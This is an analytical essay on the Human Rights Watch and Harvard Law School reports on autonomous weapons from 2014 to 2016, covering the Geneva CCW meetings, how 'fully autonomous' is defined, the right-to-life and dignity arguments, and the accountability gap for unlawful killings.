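# The Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School reports on autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

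## The three reports, their authors and the Geneva meetings

Between 2014 and 2016, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published a series of reports on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch is an international organisation that investigates and publicises abuses, and the clinic is a programme where students do legal and advocacy work alongside their instructors. Both wanted states to agree on a treaty banning "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control, before any army had them. Three of the reports make the main case. *Shaking the Foundations* (May 2014) deals with human rights law, *Mind the Gap* (2015) covers who could be held responsible in court for an unlawful killing, and *Making the Case* (2016) replies to sixteen objections to a ban. The intended readers were diplomats, and each report came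 out within days of a United Nations meeting in Geneva on these weapons.

### How the subject reached Geneva

The collaboration began with Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report on whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war. The two institutions concluded that the machines could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. They also concluded that the machines would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for what the machines did. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) called the report the first major publication on the subject by a nongovernmental organisation. That claim depends partly on the word "major". As the blog Duck of Minerva pointed out on the day of release, an association of scientists and philosophers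 had proposed a norm against autonomous weapons in 2010, and the British group Article 36 had suggested an outright ban in April 2012.

In April 2013 a coalition of nongovernmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The next month Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council that raised many objections to autonomous weapons. He called for national moratoria on their production, transfer, acquisition and use, and for an independent panel to study the matter, which was less than the Campaign asked for. That November the states party to the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting on what they call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists the decision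 as following Heyns's report, while Human Rights Watch credited the Campaign.

The CCW dates from 1980. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the convention itself contains general provisions, while its protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons. There are five protocols, and states can negotiate more. The fourth, from 1995, bans blinding lasers, which no army had yet deployed. Human Rights Watch hoped for a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, modeled on the fourth.

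Unlike the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, the CCW operates by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a mandate or a decision, as the Carnegie Council notes. In December 2016 Human Rights Watch (2016) named the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Israel, Russia and South Korea as CCW members that were developing weapons with increasing autonomy. Any of them could therefore block a ban in the CCW, however many other governments the Campaign persuaded.

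The first three meetings were informal gatherings of experts with no power to negotiate. Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the first, which lasted four days in May 2014 and drew record attendance. UN Geneva (2014) described it as a very first step. It ended without a formal outcome, but the chair circulated a four-page summary, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014). Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the next two. Representatives of 88 countries attended in April 2015, and Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, reported wide agreement that autonomous weapons need controlling but no consensus on how. According to UNODA, the mandate for the April 2016 meeting also allowed the experts to agree on recommendations to the Fifth Review Conference that December. States parties hold a review conference every five years, and it can take decisions.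 The Fifth set up the formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that succeeded the informal meetings.

Two further papers accompanied the three main reports. *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic IHRC, answers critics of a ban point by point. It is usually known by its subtitle, "12 Key Arguments". *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) is a memorandum to CCW delegates on why people should control each attack.

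| Publication | Date | Pages | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shaking the Foundations* | 12 May 2014 | 26 | First informal meeting, 13–16 May 2014 |
| "12 Key Arguments" | May 2014 | 27 | First informal meeting |
| *Mind the Gap* | 9 April 2015 | 38 | Second informal meeting, 13–17 April 2015 |
| *Meaningful Human Control* | 11 April 2016 | 16 | Third informal meeting, 11–15 April 2016 |
| *Making the Case* | 9 December 2016 | 49 | Fifth Review Conference, 12–16 December 2016 |

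The reports were timed for use at the meetings. On the first day of the 2014 meeting, Human Rights Watch (2014) told delegates from the floor about the report it had released the day before. In April 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) told them that copies of the new memorandum were at the back of the room. *Making the Case*, an enlarged version of the "12 Key Arguments", came out eight months after the last informal meeting because it was aimed at the Review Conference. Besides the ban, it recommended that states create a Group of Governmental Experts. It argued that a formal body would create the expectation of a result.

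### Authors, method and the Campaign

Bonnie Docherty wrote the 2014 and 2015 reports and was lead writer of *Making the Case*. Docherty worked for both institutions that published the reports, as a senior researcher in the Arms Division of Human Rights Watch and a senior clinical instructor at the Harvard clinic. Clinic students did much of the research. The acknowledgments list Alysa Harder, Francesca Procaccini and Caroline Sacerdote for the 2014 report. For the 2015 report they list Avery Halfon and Dean Rosenberg, who also shared in the analysis and writing, with help from four other students. Joseph Crupi, Anna Khalfaoui and Lan Mei made what the acknowledgments call major contributions to *Making the Case*. Steve Goose, director of the Arms Division, edited all three reports. Mary Wareham, the division's advocacy director, commented on the 2014 report and edited *Making the Case* with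 Goose.

Only *Mind the Gap* lists reviewers from outside the two institutions, Heather Roff and Dinah Shelton, with the standard disclaimer that the report does not necessarily reflect their views. Its footnotes also cite both of them, Roff for an article on autonomous weapons in a journal of military ethics and Shelton for a book on remedies in human rights law. Reviewers like these can catch mistakes, but one of the military lawyers who had defended the weapons would have tested the argument harder. The acknowledgments don't mention any of those lawyers.

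Human Rights Watch is best known for field investigations, in which researchers visit the place and interview survivors and witnesses. *Making the Case* cites two such reports in its footnotes, one on civilian casualties in Iraq and one on Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon. Researchers could not investigate weapons that did not exist in this way, so the autonomous weapons reports are legal analysis based on documents. *Making the Case* lists its sources as academic publications, diplomatic statements, public surveys, UN reports and international law. The reports' claims are mostly conditional, about what the weapons *would* fail to do or *could* lead to. Readers can check the interpretation of a treaty against its text, but forecasts of what machines will be unable to do are harder to check because they depend on which scientists one believes. The reports also lack the first-hand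 evidence that normally gives Human Rights Watch's work its authority.

Human Rights Watch also co-founded and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch (2014) put the coalition at 51 nongovernmental organisations in two dozen countries; by April 2016, according to Human Rights Watch (2016), it had more than 60 members, with Wareham as global coordinator. The organisation that published the legal analysis was therefore also running the lobbying effort, partly with the same staff. Its call for a binding treaty against development, production and use came before most of the analysis. The call appears in *Losing Humanity* and, in nearly the same words, in each later report. The reports are best read as briefs by a capable advocate. Most of the citations can be followed up, but readers should not expect a search for the version of autonomy that would weaken the case for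 a treaty. Wareham also wrote *Report on Activities* (2014), the Campaign's account of the first Geneva meeting, so it helps to compare it with UN documents and the work of outside reporters such as Morley.

### What counts as a fully autonomous weapon

*Mind the Gap* defines fully autonomous weapons as systems that would "select and engage targets without meaningful human control". Engaging a target means attacking it, so a machine that only finds targets, or only steers itself, falls outside the definition.

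Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School took some years to settle on their wording. In 2012 they wrote of weapons that act without human "intervention", and in May 2014 of weapons without "meaningful" human intervention. By December 2016 their test was meaningful human control over individual attacks. Specifying individual attacks rules out the easy reply that a commander controls an autonomous weapon by deciding to launch it.

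Behind the definition stands a common way of sorting robotic weapons by what is left for a person to do:

- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon can select targets and fire only on a human command.
- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it.
- With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and fires with no human input or interaction.

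The authors count every out-of-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous, along with any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the operator makes no real difference. *Losing Humanity* gives two ways this could happen: the operator may not have time to override a decision to fire, or one person may have to oversee a swarm of dozens of aircraft. The US military had already tested a swarm under a single operator with a laptop and a radio. Even a supporter of autonomous weapons, the US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, agreed that oversight would be ineffective if the operator rubber-stamped each attack. The authors did not say how much supervision is enough, and in 2012 they wrote that drawing the line would take further study.

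Their own examples show how the definition works. Remotely piloted drones such as the Predator are the easy case because they have a human in the loop, a person, often on another continent, who makes the final decision to fire. The X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft, is further from the definition because the prototype carried no weapons and so could not select and engage targets. It looks more worrying because it could take off from a carrier and land on one by itself, while an operator monitored the flight and intervened by mouse click. The authors were concerned about its two weapons bays and what a later model might do with them.

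South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, installed for testing along the border with the North in 2010, is closer. Its heat and motion sensors can detect a person two miles away by day, and it carries a machine gun or a grenade launcher. As deployed, it alerted a command centre and could not fire until a soldier gave the order. But the journal of a leading engineering institute reported that the robot also had an automatic mode in which it could fire without that order. If so, whether the robot meets the definition depends on a setting, which would complicate verifying a ban.

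Defences against incoming fire are the hardest to classify. Israel's Iron Dome detects a rocket and recommends a response, which formally keeps a human in the loop, but the operator has seconds at most to decide whether to fire. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can search for, evaluate, track and engage an incoming missile on its own. Human Rights Watch conceded that such systems attack with minimal human input but classed them as "automatic" rather than autonomous. Under this distinction, borrowed from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, an automatic machine runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, while an autonomous one adjusts to sensor data in an open environment. Human Rights Watch added that these defences seem less dangerous to civilians because they are stationary and aim at munitions.

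These are sensible reasons for treating the Phalanx differently, but they are not in the definition. Under the 2015 wording alone, a gun that selects and engages missiles without meaningful human control would qualify. Israel's Harpy raises the same problem. The authors describe it as flying to a patrol area, looking for hostile radar signals and destroying the source, and they mention no human decision in the process. Yet they group it with weapons over which people "still retain control". This matters because the authors were asking for a *preemptive* ban on weapons that, according to every report, "do not yet exist". That claim holds only if one reads the definition narrowly enough to exclude the Phalanx and the Harpy.

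### Two bodies of law

The case against these weapons draws on two branches of international law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies only in war. International human rights law protects individuals against states in both peace and war, and it sets stricter limits on killing outside armed conflict. *Losing Humanity* had dealt with war, and *Shaking the Foundations* extended the case to the police and other security forces, who might one day use the same machines to fight crime or control riots.

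Two rules of humanitarian law come up throughout. Distinction is the duty to tell combatants and military targets from civilians, and to attack only the former. In war, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, so an attack can be lawful even if the commander expects it to kill civilians.

In policing, proportionality means that the force an officer uses must match the seriousness of the threat. The UN's 1990 principles for law enforcement officials allow the intentional lethal use of firearms only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers don't weigh harm against military advantage, as the wartime test requires, so a machine built to pass that test could fail the police test badly.

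The two bodies of law overlap in war. The right to life under human rights law still prohibits arbitrary killing, but lawyers generally use humanitarian law to decide which killings in armed conflict are arbitrary. A soldier who shoots an enemy combatant in battle ordinarily violates neither body of law, whereas a police officer who shot someone with as little warning would need to show that a life was at stake.

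## Human rights law: the right to life and human dignity

In *Shaking the Foundations*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic asked whether a machine could meet the standard that binds a police officer. Human Rights Watch (2014) presented the report as the first to assess in detail the risks of autonomous weapons in law enforcement. Its main legal text is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty of 1966, which forbids depriving anyone of life "arbitrarily". The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

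1. Once armies have autonomous weapons, police and other security forces could easily adapt them.
2. A police killing is lawful only if it is necessary to protect life, a last resort and proportionate to the threat.
3. Applying each of these tests takes judgment about a particular situation, and no designer can foresee every situation.
4. Machines lack that judgment and are unlikely to acquire it in the foreseeable future.
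5. Autonomous weapons would therefore be prone to kill people arbitrarily, in violation of Article 6.

A separate argument, from human dignity, does not depend on how well the machine performs. (A third, that victims would lose their right to a remedy, is about accountability.)

### A standoff under the police rules

The Covenant's drafters considered listing the killings that the law permits but decided against it, so "arbitrarily" needs interpreting. For policing, Human Rights Watch relied mainly on the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. These principles, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990, are guidance rather than a treaty.

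Suppose a man with a kitchen knife is shouting in a car park, ten metres from a woman. Under Principle 9, an officer may use a firearm only against a grave danger, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A camera can detect the knife, and Human Rights Watch accepted that a machine could take a visible weapon into account as an officer does. But the man may intend to attack the woman or hurt himself, or he may just be drunk and frightened. An officer would judge this from his voice, face and posture, which a machine might misread. The machine's presence could also make him seem more dangerous, because someone who would drop a knife in front of a police officer may not know what to do in front of an armed robot.

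Even if the threat is real, Principle 4 requires the officer to try other means first, unless those means have no promise of working. Principle 20 stresses training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. In the car park, that means talking to the man, getting the woman away and waiting. Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a machine that could talk someone down, and thought people would respond better to a human anyway. It also saw only a remote possibility of robots that could restrain a person or take prisoners. A machine that can only shoot would have few other means to try before firing.

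Principle 5 of the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms requires officers to use proportionate force and keep injury to a minimum. If a man runs at a woman with a knife raised, shooting him may be lawful. If he throws the knife at a parked car instead, shooting him is not lawful, even though he was a plausible threat to life a few seconds earlier. An officer would also consider the man's mental state, background and demands.

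### How well the premises hold

The legal premise is the most secure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) divides the rules on police force into four requirements instead of three, but they cover almost the same ground. The premise about policing is weaker as a prediction, since Human Rights Watch listed possible uses, including riot control, the suppression of political opposition and counter-terrorism operations that fall short of war, but did not name a police force that wanted such a weapon. The argument for a preemptive ban, however, requires only that the transfer to policing be possible, which is hard to deny.

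The first problem with the 2014 argument concerns judgment. No one can program a robot for every situation, but police officers also face situations they were not trained for. They generalise from what they have learned, as machine-learning systems do with varying success. The 2014 argument was aimed at machines that follow instructions written in advance. Human Rights Watch supported its claim that machines would not acquire judgment by citing roboticists, including a 2013 public letter in which more than 270 scientists expressed scepticism. That claim was a forecast, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

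The comparison with human officers also supports both sides of the argument. Human Rights Watch granted that a machine would not act out of fear or anger. This matters in the car park, because Principle 9 allows an officer to shoot in self-defence, and a frightened officer a few metres from a knife may shoot early. A machine has no life to defend, so its owners could set it to let the man come close, and even wreck it, before anyone fired a shot. The report does not discuss this possibility.

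The report responds to the argument that machines would not feel fear by saying that they would also lack the human inhibition against killing. Its evidence includes S.L.A. Marshall's 1947 book on American soldiers in the Second World War, which estimated that 15 to 20 percent of troops would fire at the enemy. But the law of war allowed the shots those soldiers held back from, so the inhibition did not make them more law-abiding. Marshall's evidence also concerns infantry in wartime, whose situation is very different from that of police on patrol.

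The same passage contains a better argument. An autocrat who wants protesters shot needs people willing to shoot them, and even hardened troops sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle. Improving the technology would not resolve this worry and may even increase it, because an autocrat could use a machine that distinguishes peaceful protesters from everyone else to target them.

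Human Rights Watch concluded cautiously that the weapons would have "the potential" to kill arbitrarily, which is also true of armed police officers. Justifying a ban on that basis requires either evidence that machines would kill arbitrarily more often, or a reason to call a machine's killing arbitrary even when a human officer would have been right to fire. Human Rights Watch tried to justify the ban with the precautionary principle, borrowed from environmental law, which holds that states should not wait for scientific certainty when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. The principle shifts the burden of proof onto the weapons' supporters, but it does not show that machines would do worse than people.

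### Human qualities or lawful results

Human rights law seems to require that a killing meet certain tests, but not that a human being make the decision. Human Rights Watch conceded that the law does not require compassion as such, and that compassion only helps people comply. The same seems to be true of human judgment. Necessity, last resort and proportionality are conditions on the use of force, and a machine that reliably fired only when all three held would appear to satisfy them. On this reading, the right-to-life argument depends on predictions about whether machines will be able to do this.

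"Arbitrary", however, is broader than "unlawful", and the Covenant's negotiators understood it to cover unjust killings too. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch's successor to the 2014 report, cites General Comment 36 (2019) by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the Covenant. In it, the Committee counted "lack of predictability and due process of law" among the marks of an arbitrary killing. Both concern how a decision is made, so a killing by a weapon whose operators cannot predict what it will do might be arbitrary even if the particular shot turned out to be justified.

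The Committee did not require a human decision, however. It said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. That exception would have little point if only a human could ever comply. The Committee was stricter about protests in General Comment 37 (2020), which rules out fully autonomous weapons for policing an assembly, even if they perform well.

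### War, policing and the reach of the treaty

For killings in war, Human Rights Watch took the meaning of "arbitrary" from humanitarian law, as the International Court of Justice had done in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. In war, the right-to-life argument therefore depends on distinction and wartime proportionality, which *Losing Humanity* had already covered. If someone thinks a machine could obey those rules, at least at sea or in an empty desert, the Covenant gives them no reason to change their mind. Most of what the right-to-life argument adds concerns policing.

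This was awkward because the CCW is a treaty about war. Its first article, as amended in 2001, covers wars between states and civil wars but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. The article allows later protocols to set a different scope, so a protocol on autonomous weapons could cover the police if every state agreed. A ban on development and production would also affect the police indirectly, because no one could legally make the weapons for them to buy. But states could instead ban the weapons in war and allow them in policing, as they did with tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits as a method of warfare but permits for law enforcement. At the 2015 meeting, according to Wareham, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a co-founder of the Campaign, asked delegates to consider uses outside war before they became loopholes.

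### The dignity argument

The Covenant's preamble derives human rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person". Human Rights Watch took this to mean that everyone has a worth that others must respect. It argued that letting a machine decide who dies conflicts with that respect, however accurately it shoots, because a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life or what its loss means. The 2014 report covers this argument in only a few paragraphs and relies heavily on Heyns. In his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, he had written that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and "internalize" the loss of each life. He thought that if the weapons were morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence could justify them. Wareham records that the philosopher Peter Asaro made the related point to the 2014 meeting that the laws of war rest on recognising the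 humanity of those about to die.

One objection to the dignity argument is that if being killed by a weapon that comprehends nothing violates a person's dignity, then so do most deaths in modern war, since artillery shells and landmines comprehend nothing either. Human Rights Watch distinguished traditional weapons, which it called tools in human hands, from autonomous weapons, which would "make their own determinations" about lethal force. A gunner, for example, has at least had the chance to consider who the shell might kill.

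That reply works better for shells than for mines, because the soldier who buries a mine does not know who will step on it, and nobody deliberates when it goes off. Human Rights Watch could respond that mines also violate human dignity, but then the violation would predate autonomous weapons.

The reply also depends on the word "determinations", which the United States disputed in 2014. By Wareham's account, the US delegation told the meeting that weapons do not make decisions, because people set the criteria and the machine matches what its sensors detect against them. If so, the moral deliberation happens earlier, when someone writes the criteria and someone else launches the weapon. But these people have considered only a category, such as adults carrying rifles, and not the individual who fits it. Heyns objected in a 2017 article, which Human Rights Watch quotes, that one person's death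 becomes indistinguishable from the deaths of all the others within range.

An autonomous weapon differs from a sniper because no person considers the individual target before it attacks. It differs less from a bomber crew attacking a set of coordinates, and a rule that every target must receive individual consideration would also condemn much of the warfare that people conduct themselves. The rule fits policing much better, because the 1990 UN principles on the use of force already make officers attend to the person in front of them. On this point too, the human rights case against autonomous weapons is stronger in policing than in war.

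In 2015, according to Wareham's record, Canada's delegation asked about "the dignity of those whose lives could be saved" by autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch later answered that dignity depends on the process behind a killing and not just its consequences, so its objection would remain even if the machines made no errors. This answer is consistent, but it leaves open how many additional deaths would be acceptable to keep the decision in human hands. Human Rights Watch thought error-free machines extremely unlikely and did not weigh those deaths against human control, but anyone who expects the machines to save lives has to do so.

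### How delegates received the argument

Delegates at the 2014 meeting acknowledged that both humanitarian and human rights law apply to new weapons, according to Wareham, and Brazil pointed to the role of the Human Rights Council. The following year's meeting included a separate session on human rights and ethics. Heyns and Docherty spoke, and 14 states took part in the discussion. Wareham described these topics as "rarely if ever considered by the CCW".

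Cuba took the firmest position in 2015, telling the meeting that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions violated both human rights law and humanitarian law. Pakistan doubted that the weapons could comply with either. Palestine was worried about the right to life, and China said that the weapons might cause human rights problems that deserved great attention. Ireland thought the issue went beyond humanitarian law and needed attention in human rights forums. Those forums would have been better suited to the policing argument, but they were not discussing a weapons treaty.

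In Wareham's account of the session, no state argued that human rights law was out of place, but there was resistance in other forms. The United States agreed that dignity was important but warned against conflating legal and ethical questions, and suggested that autonomous weapons might help to deter human rights violations. In the separate session on law, the United Kingdom called humanitarian law "the applicable legal framework" for weapons in armed conflict, which left policing aside without the need to argue for excluding it. UN Geneva also said the meeting concerned international law and "in particular" humanitarian law, with human rights among the other subjects.

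Greece, though uneasy about delegating such decisions to machines, asked what the legal basis for prohibiting the weapons would be if they could comply fully with humanitarian law. It could think only of the Martens Clause, a provision in humanitarian treaties that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience to protect people in cases the treaties do not cover. Greece doubted that the clause was enough to produce binding rules. Supporters of the dignity argument have the same problem, because even a widely shared moral objection still has to be turned into a rule that states will sign.

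Human rights stayed on the agenda for the third meeting in April 2016, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) reported.

### "A Hazard to Human Rights" and the New York consultations

Docherty returned to the subject in 2025 with *A Hazard to Human Rights*. It keeps the three arguments from 2014 and adds three more, on peaceful assembly, discrimination and privacy.

The material on assembly is the most useful addition, because the tests for police use of force are hardest to apply at protests. Peaceful marchers may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point, and a violent counter-demonstration does not make their own march violent. Human Rights Watch also argued that a government could deter people from protesting just by letting it be known that it had autonomous weapons.

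There was now evidence of discrimination by existing systems. Human Rights Watch cited a test of three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. They were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time, but about darker-skinned women more than 20 percent of the time in one program and more than 34 percent in the other two. In another test, a model of a kind that a weapon could use would have applied force to a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the wheelchair would go forwards. Additional data only increased the model's confidence. These results show that errors affect some groups more than others. They don't prove that every future weapon would discriminate, because they come from particular programs and developers can measure and sometimes correct such errors.

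The privacy argument is weaker. Human Rights Watch expected developers to need mass surveillance to train and test the weapons. This is plausible for a weapon that recognises people but much less so for one that detects radar signals or tanks. Part of the argument is that the data collection would serve no legitimate aim because the weapons violate other rights, which assumes what the rest of the report is meant to prove.

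Human Rights Watch also changed its demands. Instead of a simple ban on fully autonomous weapons, it now wanted a treaty that would prohibit systems that operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people, and regulate the rest. The prohibition on targeting people draws heavily on the dignity argument and would apply even when a human is in control. The treaty would also expressly cover peacetime law enforcement, and states would negotiate it in a forum that decides by vote. This would avoid both the difficulty over the CCW's scope and the veto.

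In May 2025 the General Assembly convened informal consultations among states in New York. They were to discuss a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, which had noted that autonomous weapons could harm human rights. Guterres told them that "we cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines". UN News (2025) reported concerns that the weapons violate both humanitarian and human rights law "by removing human judgement from warfare", though human rights law also applies to policing, which that phrase omits. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), many states called for a new treaty, and most of them wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable systems. Both bodies of law can support a demand for predictability, and governments can make that demand without settling what dignity requires.

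In November 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, including those that end up doing so without being designed to. Türk also wanted states to prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

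## Accountability: who answers for an unlawful killing

The third argument in the 2014 human rights report was that victims of autonomous weapons would have no effective legal remedy. A year later, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic expanded this argument into *Mind the Gap*. *Mind the Gap* argued that for some unlawful killings, no court could hold anyone responsible, and it counted this accountability gap among the reasons for a ban.

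The legal basis for accountability is Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees an "effective remedy" to anyone whose rights are violated. Human Rights Watch (2014) relied on General Comment 31, in which the Human Rights Committee said states must investigate alleged violations and bring the perpetrators of the gravest ones, including arbitrary killings, to justice. In war, the Fourth Geneva Convention and Additional Protocol I also oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, such as intentional attacks on civilians. Human Rights Watch wrote that punishment is meant to deter later violations and to give victims the satisfaction of seeing someone condemned for what happened to them.

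### The aircraft and the colonel

Suppose an army sends an autonomous aircraft to destroy a column of armoured vehicles. The aircraft has done well in tests, and the colonel who launches it has no reason to expect trouble. It loses radio contact on the way. A few kilometres behind the column, it misclassifies a bus as a troop carrier. It destroys the bus and kills thirty civilians, which nobody intended or foresaw.

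A crime consists of an act and a mental state, usually intent. Human Rights Watch accepted that a machine could carry out the act but argued that it could not have the intent. The International Criminal Court could not try a machine anyway, because its jurisdiction covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. A conviction would also achieve nothing, since a machine cannot suffer or learn from punishment. Human Rights Watch added in *Making the Case* that altering the software of a "convicted" robot would probably not satisfy the victims' families.

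According to Human Rights Watch, a person who launches an autonomous weapon is directly liable only if they intended to commit a crime by doing so. The colonel, who meant to destroy a military column, would therefore not be directly liable, and by the same reasoning neither would the programmers. Even if someone did have criminal intent, the operator and the programmers could blame each other, which would make the case hard to prove.

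That leaves command responsibility, under which a superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime that the superior knew or had reason to know of. Human Rights Watch thought an autonomous weapon was enough like a soldier to bring this doctrine into play, but found four obstacles to using it:

1. The subordinate must have committed a crime. The aircraft had no intent, so it committed none.
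2. The colonel must have known about the crime or had reason to know. The Yugoslavia tribunal required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", and the colonel had only good test results.
3. The colonel must have failed to prevent or punish the crime. Nobody can punish an aircraft, and this one was out of contact and might have fired too fast for anyone to intervene.
4. The colonel must have had effective control, which means a practical ability to stop the subordinate and not just formal authority.

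The points about prevention and control largely overlap. The point about knowledge weakens after the first accident, because a commander who sends out the same model again has been warned, but it is unclear how far that warning extends. Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's error would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same programming, and whether a mistaken identification would also warn them about failures of proportionality in the wartime sense. It was most concerned about the period before any warning, when a weapon could repeat the act and no human would have a duty to stop it.

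### Suing the army or the manufacturer

If no one goes to prison, victims' families might still sue for damages. Human Rights Watch focused on the United States because American courts have a reputation as friendly to plaintiffs and American companies are among the leaders in the technology. It reasoned that if victims could not win there, they were unlikely to win elsewhere.

The US government is immune from civil suits unless it waives its immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act waives it for many claims, but three of its exceptions matter here. The discretionary function exception covers policy choices, probably including the choice of a weapon. The combatant activities exception covers fighting in wartime, and the foreign country exception covers claims that arise abroad. If the army in the example were American and the road were overseas, the families' claim could fall under all three,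 and any one would defeat it.

The combatant activities exception has already defeated a claim of this kind. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of the dead sued, and in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court held that both the government and the manufacturers of the ship's air-defence system were immune.

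Manufacturers have a further defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter crash that killed a serviceman. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. Human Rights Watch expected armies to be closely involved in designing autonomous weapons, so this defence would usually apply. It would not apply if the army had rubber-stamped the design or bought the weapon off the shelf.

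Even without immunity, the families would have to show that the aircraft was defective. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. Courts often infer one from the failure itself, because brakes built as designed do not normally fail. Civilian deaths don't support the same inference, because humanitarian law permits some attacks that kill civilians, and the aircraft may have operated exactly as programmed. US courts also appear not to have applied the manufacturing defect doctrine to software, where "nothing tangible is manufactured".

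A product has a design defect if it poses a foreseeable and unreasonable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. One test for a defect compares the product with what ordinary consumers expect, but courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. The other test weighs the product's risks against its benefits. The manufacturer could argue that the weapon spares pilots from flying over enemy territory, and the families would need expensive experts to describe a safer design when few comparable weapons existed.

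For these reasons, the families would probably lose. A government could avoid the problem with a no-fault scheme, like the US one for vaccine injuries, in which victims prove only that they were harmed. Human Rights Watch doubted that many governments would agree to one. It also argued that the weapons were not valuable enough to society to justify such a scheme, and that paying victims does not hold anyone accountable, because it involves neither blaming anyone nor acknowledging that the victim was wronged. In the press release from Human Rights Watch (2015), Docherty said that calling such killings an "accident" or "glitch" would trivialise them.

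### Crimes, mistakes and the state

A human pilot who destroyed the bus after honestly mistaking it for a troop carrier would ordinarily not have committed a war crime either. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that war crimes require wilful conduct, which usually means intent or recklessness. Ordinary negligence is not enough, though an army can discipline a soldier for it. Human Rights Watch used the term "criminal acts" for acts that would be crimes if committed with the required mental state, and it contrasted the robot with a soldier who commits a crime and can stand trial for it. A machine's mistake is better compared with a soldier's mistake, for which criminal law often punishes nobody.

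Human Rights Watch has a stronger case with acts that a person could hardly commit by mistake, such as shooting soldiers who are plainly surrendering. A human who did that could face trial, but if a machine does it because of a flaw that nobody foresaw, there is no one to charge. This gap is real but smaller than *Mind the Gap* describes.

The civil half of the argument has less to do with autonomy. According to Crootof, the *Vincennes*'s combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, but a human crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. The relatives lost in *Koohi* even though people had made the decision, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave in place the immunity that defeated their claim. Anyone troubled by the ruling has a reason to change the law on immunity, whatever they think of autonomous weapons.

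Human Rights Watch also treated the weapon as a soldier in some places and as a machine in others. For command responsibility, it treated the weapon as a subordinate and argued that the doctrine fails because the weapon has no mind and no fear of prison. For product liability, it treated the weapon as equipment. Human Rights Watch acknowledged this and said direct liability would fail on either view. But if the weapon is equipment, command responsibility was never the right doctrine. A court would ask what the person who fired a missile knew, without first asking whether the missile had committed a crime.

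The largest omission is state responsibility. Human Rights Watch conceded that responsibility "could be assigned relatively easily to the user state" but set the matter aside to concentrate on people and companies. It argued that punishing individuals deters others and that naming the guilty protects everyone else from collective blame. Those are good reasons to want trials in addition to state responsibility, but they don't show that no one answers for an unlawful killing. Under international law, the government whose army carried out the attack is responsible and owes reparation.

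This concession also weakens the legal basis of the argument. The Geneva duty to prosecute covers grave breaches, which are wilful, so if nobody acted wilfully there may be nothing to prosecute. The right to a remedy is broader, but Human Rights Watch itself says it can include "restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition", and a state can provide all of this without convicting anyone. The duty to investigate may be harder to meet. Investigators can question a pilot, but Crootof notes that even the designers of a weapon that uses neural networks may not know why it acted as it did.

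### Responsibility for the launch

Most of the military lawyers who defended autonomous weapons put responsibility on the person who launches one. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher argued that the law should judge whether the commander's decision to use the weapon was reasonable. That depends on how many of the relevant variables the weapon could assess and how accurately, how quickly the surroundings were changing, and whether its settings suited the place. The decision to launch also becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after a person last programmed it, because the risk of a result the commander did not anticipate increases.

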